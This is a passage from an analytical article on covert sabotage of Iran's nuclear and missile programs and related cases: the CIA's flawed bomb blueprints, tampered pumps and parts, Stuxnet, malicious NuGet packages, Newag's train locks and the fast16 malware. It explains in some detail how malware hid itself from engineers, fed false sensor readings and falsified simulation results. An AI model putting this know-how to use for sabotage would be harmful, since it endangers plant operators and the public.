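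The CIA had anticipated this objection and arranged for a second group of experts at the laboratory, who did not know about the sabotage, to try to make the design work. In May 1997, the officers wanted this group to certify that the design could not work "or be made to work". The group, which never suspected sabotage, reported a year later that it had fixed some of the flaws and got a bench version running after three months. Its members had more than 200 years of combined experience.

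A laboratory engineer who testified as Walter C. said the group found only about 25 percent of the flaws, according to Courthouse News. He said Iranian scientists, who were far less experienced, could never have built a working weapon from the plans. According to the cables, the officers expected the remaining flaws to take effect when Iran tried to turn a bench version into a weapon, and early success would lead Iran to commit further to the design. The cables also say the laboratory considered the design at least 20 years too advanced for a beginner and thought it would not work in a first-generation weapon even without the flaws.

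The test showed that the flaws were well hidden, but it was weaker evidence that the plans were safe to hand over. If a design has 20 fatal flaws and a team has a 90 percent chance of fixing each one, the team's chance of fixing all 20 is only about 12 percent, which is a good reason to plant many flaws. But the laboratory's experts had a working bench version after finding about a quarter of the flaws, so most of the rest cannot have been fatal at that stage. The CIA was relying on the flaws that would matter only in a finished weapon, and the group had run out of time to test those.

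The officers' standard had also slipped. In 1997 they wanted proof that nobody could make the design work, but by May 1998 they were satisfied that it would "not materially assist" Iran. The laboratory added that the plans disclosed no Restricted Data, the legal category for American nuclear weapons secrets. But Iran could learn a good deal from a design copied from a Russian original, even if it contained no Restricted Data.

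The experts also had no reason to distrust what they were reading, whereas the Iranians did, by Risen's account. In a passage reproduced in emptywheel's *Walter Pincus' Great Intelligence Work* (2015), he wrote that Merlin saw something "obviously" wrong with the blueprints and mentioned it in his letter to the Iranians. Merlin testified that Risen's passages about his having second thoughts were completely untrue. Middle East Eye argued from the cables and Merlin's testimony that he had noticed only a mismatch between the drawings and the parts list, not a planted flaw. That is probably closer to the truth, since it rests on the trial record and Risen relied on anonymous sources. This version is still awkward for the CIA, because a mismatch could have made the Iranians doubt the whole package. emptywheel's *Merlin*, a critical reading of the trial evidence, adds that the second Russian engineer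 had problems with the blueprints too.

The argument that the design was too advanced for Iran to use is weaker than it looks. If Iran could not have used even a sound version, the planted flaws made little difference. Iran could also keep the plans, and a design 20 years too advanced for a beginner becomes more useful as the beginner learns.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing* (2015), prosecutors defended the operation as carefully vetted and disclosed that the CIA had also used the program against other countries. They were seeking a long sentence, which gave them a strong reason to make the leaked secret look valuable. They also quoted Condoleezza Rice, the former national security adviser, who testified that the program was one of the few ways the president had to act against Iran's nuclear program. Having few alternatives is a reason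 to accept some risk, but it doesn't reduce the risk. No public evidence shows that the plans helped Iran's nuclear program, as Risen suggested they might have, or delayed it.

### Vacuum pumps and the Tinner family

Enriching uranium in centrifuges requires good vacuum pumps, and Iran bought some of its equipment through the black market run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss vacuum specialist, had worked with Khan since the mid-1970s. The New York Times reported that the CIA recruited his son Urs in 2000, that Urs brought in his father and brother, and that the family helped the agency sabotage equipment bound for Libya and Iran. The newspaper also reported that in 2003 and 2004 IAEA inspectors found pumps in both countries that looked fine but did not work properly because someone had skillfully damaged them. AFP's *CIA used Swiss to thwart foreign nuclear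 programs* reported that a CIA spokesman would not discuss the Tinners but called the disruption of Khan's network a significant success.

The evidence for the pumps is stronger than the evidence that the Tinner family helped alter them. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Note on Eli Lake's New Report* traced the story to a 2005 article in the German magazine *Focus* about seven pumps that their maker sold to national laboratories in 2000 and that ended up in Iran and Libya. An unnamed senior official close to the IAEA said that one of the pumps reached Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, through a trading company in Dubai. The institute did not know whether the Tinners were involved in the transfer, and warned that people often exaggerated the family's role.

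Sabotaged parts are even harder to connect to particular breakdowns at Natanz. Intelligence and weapons specialists quoted in Derasat's *Unstated Factor in Iran Talks* said that the aim was to cause failures that seemed random but were frequent enough to hold the program back. Ian Stewart, a nuclear expert at King's College London who had worked for the British defense ministry, said that the sabotage had "clearly slowed things down". Iran exhibited equipment that it said foreigners had tampered with, including pressure sensors, industrial pumps and centrifuge parts. But if saboteurs succeed in making damage look like bad luck, outsiders can't tell how many of the plant's failures were sabotage. The best-documented attack on Natanz, the Stuxnet malware, worked through the plant's controllers.

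### Missile parts

*U.S. Revives Secret Program to Sabotage Iranian Missiles* (Sanger and Broad, 2019) reported, citing current and former officials, that the Trump administration had accelerated an effort begun under George W. Bush to slip faulty parts and materials into Iran's aerospace supply chains. It also reported that 67 percent of Iran's orbital launches had failed over 11 years, compared with 5 percent of similar launches worldwide.

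That comparison is weaker evidence of sabotage than it seems, because most of the world's launches use rockets that engineers have already debugged. If the 67 percent represents 8 failures in 12 launches, and a new program would lose half its rockets even without sabotage, then such a program would have 8 or more failures in 12 launches about one time in five. A record like Iran's would therefore not be unusual for a new program working under sanctions, though a mature program would almost never have one.

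The saboteurs seldom learn whether anyone installed their parts. The Jerusalem Post's *White House accelerates secret program to sabotage Iran missiles*, which summarized the Times report, describes one exception, an Iranian-made missile that landed in Baghdad's Green Zone without exploding and had one of the altered parts inside. This is the most specific evidence that an altered part ended up in a weapon, but it comes from a single unnamed former official. Even if he was right about the part, the missile may have failed for some other reason.

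### What Iran has claimed

In August 2023, Iran said it had foiled an Israeli plot to sell it rigged connectors, the plugs that join a missile's electronics. Mehdi Farahi, the deputy defense minister, said enemy agents had tried to plant an "explosive and undetectable circuit" that would go off at a set time, according to AFP's *Iran says foiled Israeli sabotage plot against missile sector* (2023). He also said Iran had monitored the plot from the start and arrested those involved. This suggests that Iran discovered the plot by watching people, since inspectors were unlikely to find an undetectable circuit. Iranian media claimed that technicians removed the rigged sections and rebuilt the connectors for safe use, according to *Iran Uncovers Massive Mossad Plot to Sabotage Defense Industry* (2023). The same media said Iran had found the parts before they entered production, but Gambrell noted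 that the television broadcast did not say when Iran found them or whether any had already gone into missiles.

Mohammad Javad Zarif, a former Iranian foreign minister, said in January 2025 that Iran had found explosives in centrifuge equipment it had bought. In remarks quoted by Iran International, he blamed sanctions, saying that Iran could not order from manufacturers and had to go through several intermediaries, and that Israel needed to infiltrate only one of them. Zarif had an interest in blaming sanctions for what was also a failure of Iranian security. Still, anyone who buys in secret has this weakness. For example, in September 2024, thousands of pagers and walkie-talkies belonging to the Lebanese group Hezbollah blew up, killing at least 32 people.

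Iran's latest claim is also its weakest. On April 14, 2026, the Fars news agency reported that American communications devices in Isfahan had suddenly stopped working during a US attack. Ta Nea's *Ιράν* (2026) listed the makers as Cisco, Juniper, Fortinet and the Latvian company MikroTik. Fars cited unnamed cybersecurity sources, who promised that Iranian laboratories would soon produce technical proof. Thubron's *Iran claims US botnets or backdoors disabled routers* called the allegation unverified, and Iran's internet blackout made it very hard for outsiders to check.

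Because Iran had largely cut itself off from the global internet, a remote command would have had to reach the equipment another way. Iranian media suggested a satellite signal or a preset time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran claims US exploited networking equipment backdoors during strikes*. A preset time would work only if the saboteur knew the hour of the attack when setting it. Bombing that cut the power would also take down equipment from four manufacturers at once, without a hidden function in any of it. Without the promised proof, a power cut seems the more likely explanation.

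### A corrupted design compared with a corrupted part

A buyer can open a pump, run it and compare it with a sound one, but must check every unit because a saboteur may have altered only a few. A design needs checking only once, but a buyer who wants stolen plans usually has no sound copy to compare them with. Calculations will expose some design errors, while others appear only when someone builds the device. A design flaw is also easier to explain as a mistake than a bomb hidden in a connector. If Iran found a flaw, the CIA's laboratory planned to blame a memory lapse by the supposed Russian designer.

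Flawed designs give away far more true knowledge than rigged parts do. A rigged version of a pump sold openly to laboratories teaches the buyer little that a sound one would not, and at worst for the saboteur, it keeps working. Plans for something the buyer has never managed to build are valuable because of what they get right, and the saboteur can make them more convincing only by getting more right. This is why the CIA needed a certificate for its blueprints before it could get approval to use them.

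A flawed design is also easier to repair than a rigged part, provided that the buyer finds the flaws. Correcting the design fixes every unit built afterward, and the correction is easy to copy. Nesting the flaws makes repair harder, but the laboratory's own experts showed that it is still possible. A bad pump has to be replaced, which does nothing about the others still in service, and the replacement may have to come through the same middleman.

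## Stuxnet and other sabotage of industrial controllers

Stuxnet, the best-documented sabotage at Natanz, used malicious software rather than faulty parts. A Belarusian antivirus company reported it in June 2010. The software changed the instructions that the plant's Siemens controllers ran, without physically damaging the controllers. They then put dangerous stress on centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while operators in the control room saw normal readings.

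Most of what is known about Stuxnet comes from technical analysis of its code, above all *Stuxnet Dossier*, by a team at the American security company Symantec, and *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by Ralph Langner, a specialist in control-system security. These analyses show what the code was built to do. The evidence on who wrote it is weaker. David Sanger of the New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported in June 2012 that it was an American operation code-named Olympic Games.

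### Controller, programming computer and screen

An industrial controller runs a program in a constant loop, reading sensors and sending commands to valves and motors. It has no screen or keyboard. Engineers write the program on an ordinary Windows computer with the manufacturer's software, which for these Siemens controllers is called Step 7, and load it into the controller, which can then run without the computer. Operators watch the plant through a separate program, which takes its figures from the controller's memory.

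Plant operators know the pressure in a pipe only as a number that the controller supplies, and engineers can inspect the controller's program only through the programming software. Stuxnet exploited both limitations. Symantec found that it replaced the file that Step 7, the programming software, uses to communicate with the controller. The replacement passed most requests along unchanged, but it hid the malicious code from any engineer who used the infected computer to check the program.

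False readings matter as much as false commands because they keep engineers from suspecting the controller, as in the earlier example of the cooling pump. They also keep alarms from going off, so the attacker can repeat the attack every month.

False readings can also do damage by themselves, because automatic equipment acts on them. At Natanz, each exhaust valve had a small pressure controller that opened it to release gas when the pressure in a group of centrifuges rose too high. Langner thought, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet recalibrated the pressure sensors so that any pressure registered as normal and the valves never opened. Independent relief valves are one reason to doubt the 1982 pipeline claim, but at Natanz the attackers could reach the equivalent valves through a data link between the pressure controllers and the Siemens controller.

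### Reaching an isolated plant

The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry Stuxnet in. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a later Symantec analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that the earliest known version spread only inside Step 7 project files. An engineer who opened an infected file, perhaps from a USB stick, infected the computer he used to program controllers. The attackers had registered servers for this version by November 2005. Someone submitted a copy to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was.

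Versions from 2009 and 2010 also spread by themselves, through local networks and USB sticks. Each copy kept a record of the computers it had passed through, which let Symantec trace about 12,000 infections back to five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. The attackers infected those organizations ten times between June 2009 and May 2010. In one case, the infection came 12 hours after the attackers compiled the code, which suggests they had a quick way in, unless a computer's clock was wrong.

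Langner argued that the attackers got in through contractors who had legitimate access to Natanz. These contractors had weaker security than the plant did, and they connected their laptops and USB sticks to its most important systems. He took the change in how the code spread as a sign that the attackers had lost direct access to authorized staff, or had never had it for the part of the plant they now wanted to attack.

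Stuxnet's code does not reveal whether the person who carried it into the plant did so knowingly. Symantec wrote that an insider or a contractor, willing or unknowing, might have introduced it. The attackers also needed detailed plans of the plant, which Symantec suggested an insider or earlier malware had stolen. Symantec labeled this whole scenario speculation. An unwitting contractor is the simpler explanation for the delivery, but the plans are harder to explain without a human source or prolonged spying.

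### How the code recognized its target

By September 2010, Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. It had to spread widely to reach a few controllers, but damage at other factories would have exposed it. The attackers therefore designed its payload to activate only where the equipment matched a description of the target plant.

The early version read the labels engineers had given valves and sensors. McDonald and colleagues report that it looked for modules with up to 18 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges), each cascade containing 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. The expected module names, A21 to A28, included those publicly known at Natanz.

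The later version checked for at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of motors, made by either of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. It then monitored the motors for about 13 days to confirm that they were running within a particular range of speeds. A water plant or factory with the same Siemens controller would almost certainly have failed these tests.

The later version's link to Natanz was at first uncertain. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) could not confirm that the plant used those converters, and officials close to the IAEA told them the agency did not know either. However, one attack sequence returned the motors to 1,064 cycles per second. A government official had given the same researchers that figure in 2008 as the design frequency of the IR-1, the centrifuge installed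 at Natanz. The labels in the early version later made the case much stronger, because it is hard to think of another plant that would fit them.

### Closing the valves

Enrichment centrifuges spin uranium gas at near-vacuum pressure, and a moderate rise in pressure strains their rotors. Iran's IR-1 centrifuges broke often, so engineers at Natanz fitted each one with valves that could isolate it while the rest of the cascade kept running. The early version of Stuxnet used these protective valves to cause damage.

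The code first waited about a month, until the cascades were running steadily. It then recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop to the screens, the alarms and the controller's own program. Meanwhile, it closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the cascades but could not leave, which raised the pressure in the centrifuges that were still connected. This could last about two hours before the code restored normal operation.

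Two research teams found that Stuxnet gave the controller's program pre-recorded inputs. Langner published the finding in November 2010, and Langner (2011) noted that Symantec had verified it. The finding therefore has stronger support than a single company's analysis would provide.

The attackers seem to have limited the damage on purpose. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), the attack affected six of the 18 cascades in a module, which could have damaged many centrifuges without breaking enough to make the operators suspicious. Langner pointed out that the attackers could have let the pressure rise until the gas turned solid, destroying hundreds of machines at once, but Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. He concluded that the aim was to wear the rotors out early, so that they would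 break later and look like more of the plant's routine failures.

Nobody outside Iran knows whether the valve attack worked. It depended on an exact cascade layout, so it would have become useless when Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades. McDonald and colleagues inferred that the attack had not fully met the attackers' goals because the attackers changed their method.

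### Changing the speed

The version that spread from 2009 attacked the motors instead of the valves. It set their speed to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, up from the normal 63,000 or so, which strained the rotors. About 27 days later, it set the speed to 120 and then back up, over 50 minutes, which took the rotors through speeds at which they vibrate and can break. It then continued to alternate between the two attacks.

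The rotors may not have reached the ordered speeds. Albright and colleagues calculated that the converters accelerated by about 0.35 cycles per second every second. In 15 minutes, a motor starting at 1,064 cycles per second would gain about 317 and reach 1,381, just short of the roughly 1,400 at which the rotor's aluminum wall would fail. Vibration might have broken the rotor sooner. Albright's group also thought the machines might have slowed too gradually to come near a stop. Langner, by contrast, assumed that they almost stopped, and wrote that staff in the hall should have been able to hear the slowdown without their ear protectors.

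During the speed attack, the later version of Stuxnet suspended the controller's genuine program, which then stopped updating the memory that a monitoring screen would read. Any such screen would have kept showing the last normal value. Rotor speed hardly varies in normal operation, so a frozen number would have looked right. Pressure varies constantly, which is presumably why the earlier attack needed to replay recorded readings. Many accounts say that the speed attack also used a recording, but Langner, who discovered the replay, called this a misconception.

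Langner thought the attackers had become less worried about discovery by 2009, which fits the cruder code. He also suggested that someone may have seen a benefit in showing the world what such a weapon could do, but this is speculation. A simpler explanation is that the attackers had lost access to their target and accepted a greater risk of discovery to regain it. They also gave up some control, since Langner found nothing in the code that would have let them disable it on an infected controller.

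### Siemens equipment and Siemens

Iran obtained this general type of Siemens controller in 2002 or 2003, and the IAEA established that Iran had probably diverted the equipment to its nuclear program. Siemens later stopped selling controllers to Iran. Albright and colleagues write that any Iran acquired afterward came through illicit trade.

The attackers changed the software on the Siemens equipment after it had been exported and put into use. The published analyses do not show that Siemens agreed to this or knew about it. The attackers understood the product well, but they could have learned how it worked by buying one. Langner found that on the controller itself they relied on ordinary features, such as the ability to load new code, and needed no secret flaw. They also misused digital certificates belonging to two other companies, Realtek and JMicron, to make parts of Stuxnet pass as legitimate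 Windows software.

Albright and colleagues mention an earlier operation in which a foreign intelligence service reportedly tampered with power units that Iran had bought in Turkey. Such altered parts have to get past the buyer's inspection, but Stuxnet arrived after that inspection, so checking the controllers on delivery could not have found it.

### Centrifuges lost

Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692 installed. Quarterly IAEA reports show the trouble in module A26, where 12 of the 18 cascades were enriching uranium in June 2009 but only six were by November. By the end of January 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades, which held 1,804 centrifuges.

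Ordinary breakage does not explain a loss this large. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10 percent of the centrifuges failed each year. At that rate, about 75 of the module's 2,952 machines would have failed in three months. A batch of badly made centrifuges could explain the loss, but installation had begun in early 2008, and Albright and colleagues saw no reason why a manufacturing fault would take so long to appear.

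The timing of the losses fits Stuxnet. The first known infection with the 2009 version dates from June 23 of that year, which left several months for the code to reach the plant and attack repeatedly. The waves of infections from March to May 2010 came too late to cause these losses, though the March version accounts for 69 percent of the infections Symantec traced.

Iranian officials contradicted each other. On November 23, 2010, Ali Akbar Salehi, head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said vigilance had prevented any harm. Six days later, a report quoted President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad as saying that enemies had used software in electronic parts to cause problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". He had no obvious reason to invent the damage, so Stuxnet probably did break centrifuges. The figure of 1,000 is less certain because it is the number of centrifuges Iran replaced, whatever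 had broken them. Even Langner, who knew the code well, called the outcome unclear.

### Time lost

*Stuxnet*, an article in Inquiries Journal, reports that US officials claimed a setback of 18 months to two years. Langner also estimated two years. But he thought that destroying every operating centrifuge at once would have set Iran back no more than two years, so the estimate seems high for the loss of about a ninth of the installed machines.

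A rough calculation suggests the same. If 1,000 centrifuges had stood idle for a full year, the about 4,000 that Iran was running in the summer of 2010 could have made up the lost work in three months. A two-year setback would have to come mostly from indirect effects, such as slower expansion and the months that engineers spent looking for the fault. These effects may have been real, since six of the cascades in module A26 were still out of use in August 2010, and Iran briefly stopped enrichment at the plant that November without explanation.

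In February 2011, the Institute for Science and International Security called Stuxnet's effect significant and said that the attack had "rattled the Iranians", in a passage quoted in Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). But it found that Stuxnet had not delayed the buildup of enriched uranium. Iran Times reported that the institute also thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. The institute counted about 11,000 as installed or already broken, so if Iran could not get more material, each further loss would have hurt more.

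Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, was more skeptical and called the evidence of any impact circumstantial and inconclusive. She argued that the attack was "of net benefit to Iran" (quoted in Datamation's *Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran's Nuclear Capabilities*) because it exposed weaknesses that Iran would otherwise have missed and because production rose in the following year. The Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why* added that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

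Production rose, so Stuxnet did not cripple it, but the attack may have delayed it, because production might otherwise have risen faster. The evidence best fits the institute's view that Stuxnet caused a temporary slowdown. Barzashka claims that Iran benefited overall, but there is too little public evidence to show that it gained more from fixing its weaknesses than it lost in machines and time.

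### Malicious code packages

Stuxnet's creators had to get their code into a guarded plant. A more recent saboteur instead published malicious code on NuGet, a public service from which programmers download ready-made components, called packages, to build into their own software. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025), from the security company Socket, describes nine packages that would crash applications, disrupt databases or interfere with industrial controllers.

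An account named "shanhai666" published the packages in 2023 and 2024, and users downloaded them 9,488 times, according to *Nine NuGet packages disrupt DBs and industrial systems with time-delayed payloads* (Paganini, 2025). The download figure doesn't measure the number of victims, because one user can download a package many times and never run it. Nobody has publicly identified the person behind the account or explained the motive, and nothing published links the packages to a state.

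The NuGet package Sharp7Extend targets Siemens S7 controllers, the family that Stuxnet attacked. SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages* reported that it could shut down a controller or corrupt data so that critical commands failed 80 percent of the time. Because some commands would still work, an operator who kept trying would often succeed and might blame a bad cable. Kush Pandya of Socket warned that affected plants might already be seeing failures that looked like communication problems.

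The delayed triggers in the other packages are set for August 2027 and November 2028. Siemens' *On the Malicious NuGet Packages Containing Logic Bombs* (2025) lists October 28, 2024, as the latest update to any of the nine packages, nearly three years before the first trigger date. By that trigger date, the programmer who chose the package may have left the company. Sharp7Extend instead acts from installation and stops after June 6, 2028, so any plant that still uses it remains exposed until then.

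Siemens was again only the maker of the targeted equipment. The malicious code was in a third party's software package, so a customer could have bought a sound controller, configured it correctly and still let the code in through another program.

### The Newag trains

In the Polish case, the accused saboteur is the manufacturer. The trains were sold domestically and the dispute is commercial, but a manufacturer that can hide a lock in trains it sells at home could also hide one in trains it exports.

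In 2022, four Impuls trains operated by Lower Silesian Railways would not start. The operator had sent them to an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), instead of to Newag, the Polish company that made them, according to Railway Technology. The dispute eventually covered 11 trains. SPS could not find the fault and hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, who got the trains running after two months of analysis.

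According to Gizmodo's *How a Group of Train Hackers Exposed a Right-to-Repair Nightmare*, the researchers compared the software of working and disabled trains. They said they had found code that stopped a train if its GPS showed it had spent time at a competitor's workshop, or if certain parts had been fitted without a serial number approved by Newag. Another function was supposed to stop the train after a million kilometers, according to RAILTARGET. In December 2023, the researchers said publicly that they were confident Newag had done this deliberately.

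Newag denies the allegations, calling them slander and part of an illegal "black PR" campaign by competitors, according to The Tech Tribune's *Polish Hackers Fix Sabotaged Trains, Face Lawsuits from Railway Giant Newag*. It also claimed that SPS could not do the repairs and had invented a conspiracy to cover its failure. SPS did have money at stake and was paying the researchers. But Poland's computer emergency response team judged the researchers' conclusions trustworthy, and other railways reported similar breakdowns after the story became public. It is also hard to see how an ordinary fault would include the locations of rival workshops.

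Newag sued SPS and the researchers in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement, seeking €1.37 million (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*). SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the trains' downtime. Newag's case opened on August 28, 2024. According to Woźniak's *Newag admits*, the company conceded that the researchers had not modified the trains' software.

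The concession may help Newag on copyright. The EU's highest court has held that a lawful buyer may decompile a program (turn it back into readable code) to correct errors. If the researchers corrected nothing, Newag can argue that the ruling does not protect them. But the concession also makes it harder to suggest that the researchers planted the locks. The copyright claim could succeed regardless of who wrote the locks, so a verdict on it might not settle who wrote them. The court is more likely to address that question when it rules on the defamation claim.

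### The cases compared

| Case | Author | Trigger | Payload | Means of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, early version | Reportedly the United States | A plant laid out like Natanz, after weeks of steady running | Closed valves and replayed normal readings | Analysts recognized an old sample after they had studied the later version |
| Stuxnet, later version | Reportedly the United States | Enough converters of two makes, running at centrifuge speeds | Changed rotor speeds while the reported values stayed frozen | An antivirus company found it on Windows computers |
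| Sharp7Extend | Unknown | Active from installation until June 6, 2028 | Shutdowns and failed commands | Socket found it in the public library |
| Newag trains | Newag, according to Dragon Sector; Newag denies it | Time at a rival's workshop, unapproved parts or distance traveled | Train will not start | Researchers compared working and disabled trains |

The triggers give some evidence about who wrote the code. Stuxnet's trigger required knowledge of a secret plant, which suggests that its author had good intelligence on Iran. The reported train locks would have hurt workshops that competed with Newag, so the company had a motive, although a motive isn't proof. The triggers in the packages are only dates and would affect anyone who installed the code, so they give little evidence of whom the author wanted to harm.

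The victims' routine checks did not find the sabotage in any of these cases. Stuxnet was discovered because it had spread to so many ordinary computers, and Langner thought the valve attack might have stayed unknown without the later version. Dragon Sector found the sabotage partly because it could compare the disabled trains with working ones. Engineers at Natanz could have compared controllers in the same way, but only with a clean computer, because an infected one would have hidden the difference.

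## fast16: malware that falsified physics simulations

The fast16 malware dates from the same period as Stuxnet, but it changed the results of engineers' physics simulations rather than attacking machines that were already running. Engineers simulate crashes and explosions because real tests are expensive, dangerous or hard to hide, so wrong results can mislead a project before anyone has built anything.

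SentinelOne, an American security company, made fast16 public in April 2026. Other teams have since analyzed the code, and what it does is now fairly well established, but who wrote it and whom it harmed can still only be inferred.

### From an odd file to a leaked list

SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes how researchers discovered the malware while looking for the first advanced Windows malware built around Lua, a small programming language that lets attackers add functions without rebuilding the whole program. They found a file named svcmgmt.exe, which looked like an ordinary background service. Somebody had uploaded it years earlier to VirusTotal, a site that runs suspicious files through many antivirus engines. Only one engine flagged it, and with limited confidence.

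svcmgmt.exe still contained a file path from its programmer's computer, ending in "fast16.pdb". The path belonged to a driver, a low-level component of the operating system, but svcmgmt.exe is not a driver. The name led the researchers to a second file, fast16.sys, which carries out the sabotage. The internal date of fast16.sys is July 19, 2005, and that of svcmgmt.exe is August 30, 2005. A programmer can fake such dates, but the rest of the code is consistent with them. The driver cannot run on Windows 7 or later, and svcmgmt.exe checks for security products from the early 2000s.

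The name fast16 had already appeared in public in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked material from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The material included a list of drivers that NSA hackers might find on a computer they had broken into, with advice on which were friendly and which were a reason to pull back. The advice for fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on".

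Kim Zetter, the journalist who had interviewed Reed about the pipeline, reported in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026) that Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found the sample in 2019 but failed for years to decipher it. He and Vitaly Kamluk, an independent researcher, then worked out its purpose with the help of AI.

Zetter treats fast16 and Stuxnet as products of the same period, because Stuxnet's developers were already preparing it in late 2005. SentinelLABS wrote that fast16 predates Stuxnet by at least five years, but that is true only when counting from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. If both programs came from the United States or its allies, they may have been parts of one campaign.

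### Evidence of American or allied authorship

The leaked list is the best evidence of where fast16 came from. An agency would plausibly tell its hackers to ignore a driver that belonged to it or to an ally, but it might also do so for someone else's driver that it had judged harmless to its own work. The list also gives only names, so the link depends on two drivers having the same unusual name. Coincidence is unlikely, but the list can establish at most that the NSA knew about fast16.

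The other evidence is weaker. The files contain version markers in a style from Unix systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which SentinelLABS took as a sign of veteran engineers from a government or military program, but many countries had such engineers. SentinelLABS also looked for a shared source behind several families of Lua-based malware and found no sign of one. The malware's apparent purpose, sabotaging nuclear weapons research, fits American and Israeli policy toward Iran, but that doesn't prove either country was responsible.

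No government has admitted to writing the malware, and writers differ on how strongly this evidence points to the United States. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* said that the United States "may have" developed it. Zetter thought the author was likely the United States, Israel or another ally. The security expert Bruce Schneier went further in *Fast16 Malware* (2026), calling it "almost certainly state-sponsored, probably US in origin". The Chinese security firm Antiy presented American authorship as a fact in *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Zetter's wording fits the evidence best, because the list doesn't show whether the tool was American or allied.

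### From the network to the program

Once fast16 was on a computer, svcmgmt.exe checked for 18 security products, mostly firewalls, and by default did not spread if it found one. Otherwise it copied itself to other Windows machines through shared folders. Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) reports that the malware spread only to nearby machines with the kind of address that organizations use internally, and concludes that its developers did not want it to leave the target's network. This limit, which the later versions of Stuxnet lacked, may be one reason fast16 stayed hidden for so long.

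On each machine, svcmgmt.exe could install the driver, which loaded whenever the computer started and sat between the disk and the rest of Windows. The driver did nothing until the desktop appeared, then checked each program file that Windows read from the disk for a mark left by Intel's compiler (the tool that turns source code into a program the computer can run). The malware's developers evidently knew that their target programs had been built with this compiler, and checking for the mark let the driver skip most other software.

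The driver then compared the program's instructions with 101 rules, each describing a short sequence of machine code. When a rule matched, the driver either recorded where the program kept some value or redirected the program to the saboteur's own code. When SentinelLABS ran the rules against a large collection of software from the period, fewer than ten files matched two or more. Most of the inserted code only redirected the program, as malware often does, but one larger block scaled numbers that the program had calculated.

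These changes existed only in the computer's memory. The program file on the disk was unchanged, so an engineer who inspected it on a clean computer would have found nothing wrong. If the engineer had reinstalled the program, the driver would have altered the new copy as soon as someone opened it, so the engineer would have had to find the driver itself.

### Which simulations it changed

SentinelLABS named three possible targets: LS-DYNA, an American program for simulating impacts and explosions; PKPM, which Chinese engineers use to design buildings; and MOHID, a Portuguese program that models water. In May 2026, Symantec confirmed that LS-DYNA was a target and added AUTODYN, a similar commercial program. According to Zetter, Symantec's researchers thought there might be one more target that they could not identify.

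PKPM and MOHID now look doubtful as candidates. Matching two of 101 rules is weak evidence, and unrelated programs built with the same compiler can share short instruction sequences. Every dated PKPM file on SentinelLABS's list is from December 2005 or later, after the date in the driver. Older versions could have contained the same sequences, but nobody has shown that fast16 did anything inside either program.

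In LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, the malware tampered only with full-scale simulations of blasts and detonations. For the two tampering methods that Symantec tied to a particular program, the code first checked that the user had selected one of a few mathematical models, most of them for high explosives. It then waited for a certain simulated quantity to reach five times its starting value, and for the simulated material to become denser than uranium can be without shock compression. Homeland Security Newswire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, which carries the Institute for Science and International Security's analysis, notes that this is far denser than the metals that the programs' commercial users commonly study.

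Symantec concluded that the malware almost certainly targeted nuclear weapons research, and it is hard to think of another purpose that fits all these conditions. A carmaker with fast16 on its network would still have got correct crash simulations. The conditions limited the sabotage to its intended target, as Stuxnet's checks for the layout of Natanz did.

### A reduction that slides

A few weeks before Symantec identified the targets, the security researcher Ruben Santamarta described how the malware changed the numbers. *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), on his blog Reversemode, identifies three stages in the block of arithmetic. At first, the code passes the simulation's values through unchanged. Beyond a certain point it reduces them along a straight line, and beyond a second point it returns a fixed low value. It sets the line once, shortly before the attack begins, and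 doesn't adjust it during the rest of the simulation.

Symantec found the same linear reduction in LS-DYNA, where the malware lowered the stress values that represent pressure inside the material. The tampering starts at one density and would reach its full effect at a higher one. Between them, the engineer sees a share of the true value equal to 1 − 0.99*x*, where *x* is the fraction of the way from the lower density to the higher. That share would fall from 100 percent at the lower density to 1 percent at the higher.

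Suppose the simulation has gone one tenth of the way and the true output is 500. The engineer sees 1 − 0.099, or about 90 percent, of that output, which is roughly 450. Halfway along, the engineer would see about 250. A simulation need not get halfway, because the end point only sets the slope of the line. Symantec's published test went about a tenth of the way.

A gradual slope is harder to notice than a sudden drop, because a real material might behave that way. David Albright, head of the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zetter that engineers would probably not have found a reduction of 1 to 5 percent unusual. With this slope, the error passes 5 percent about a twentieth of the way along, so a simulation that went much further would have looked stranger than Albright's figures suggest.

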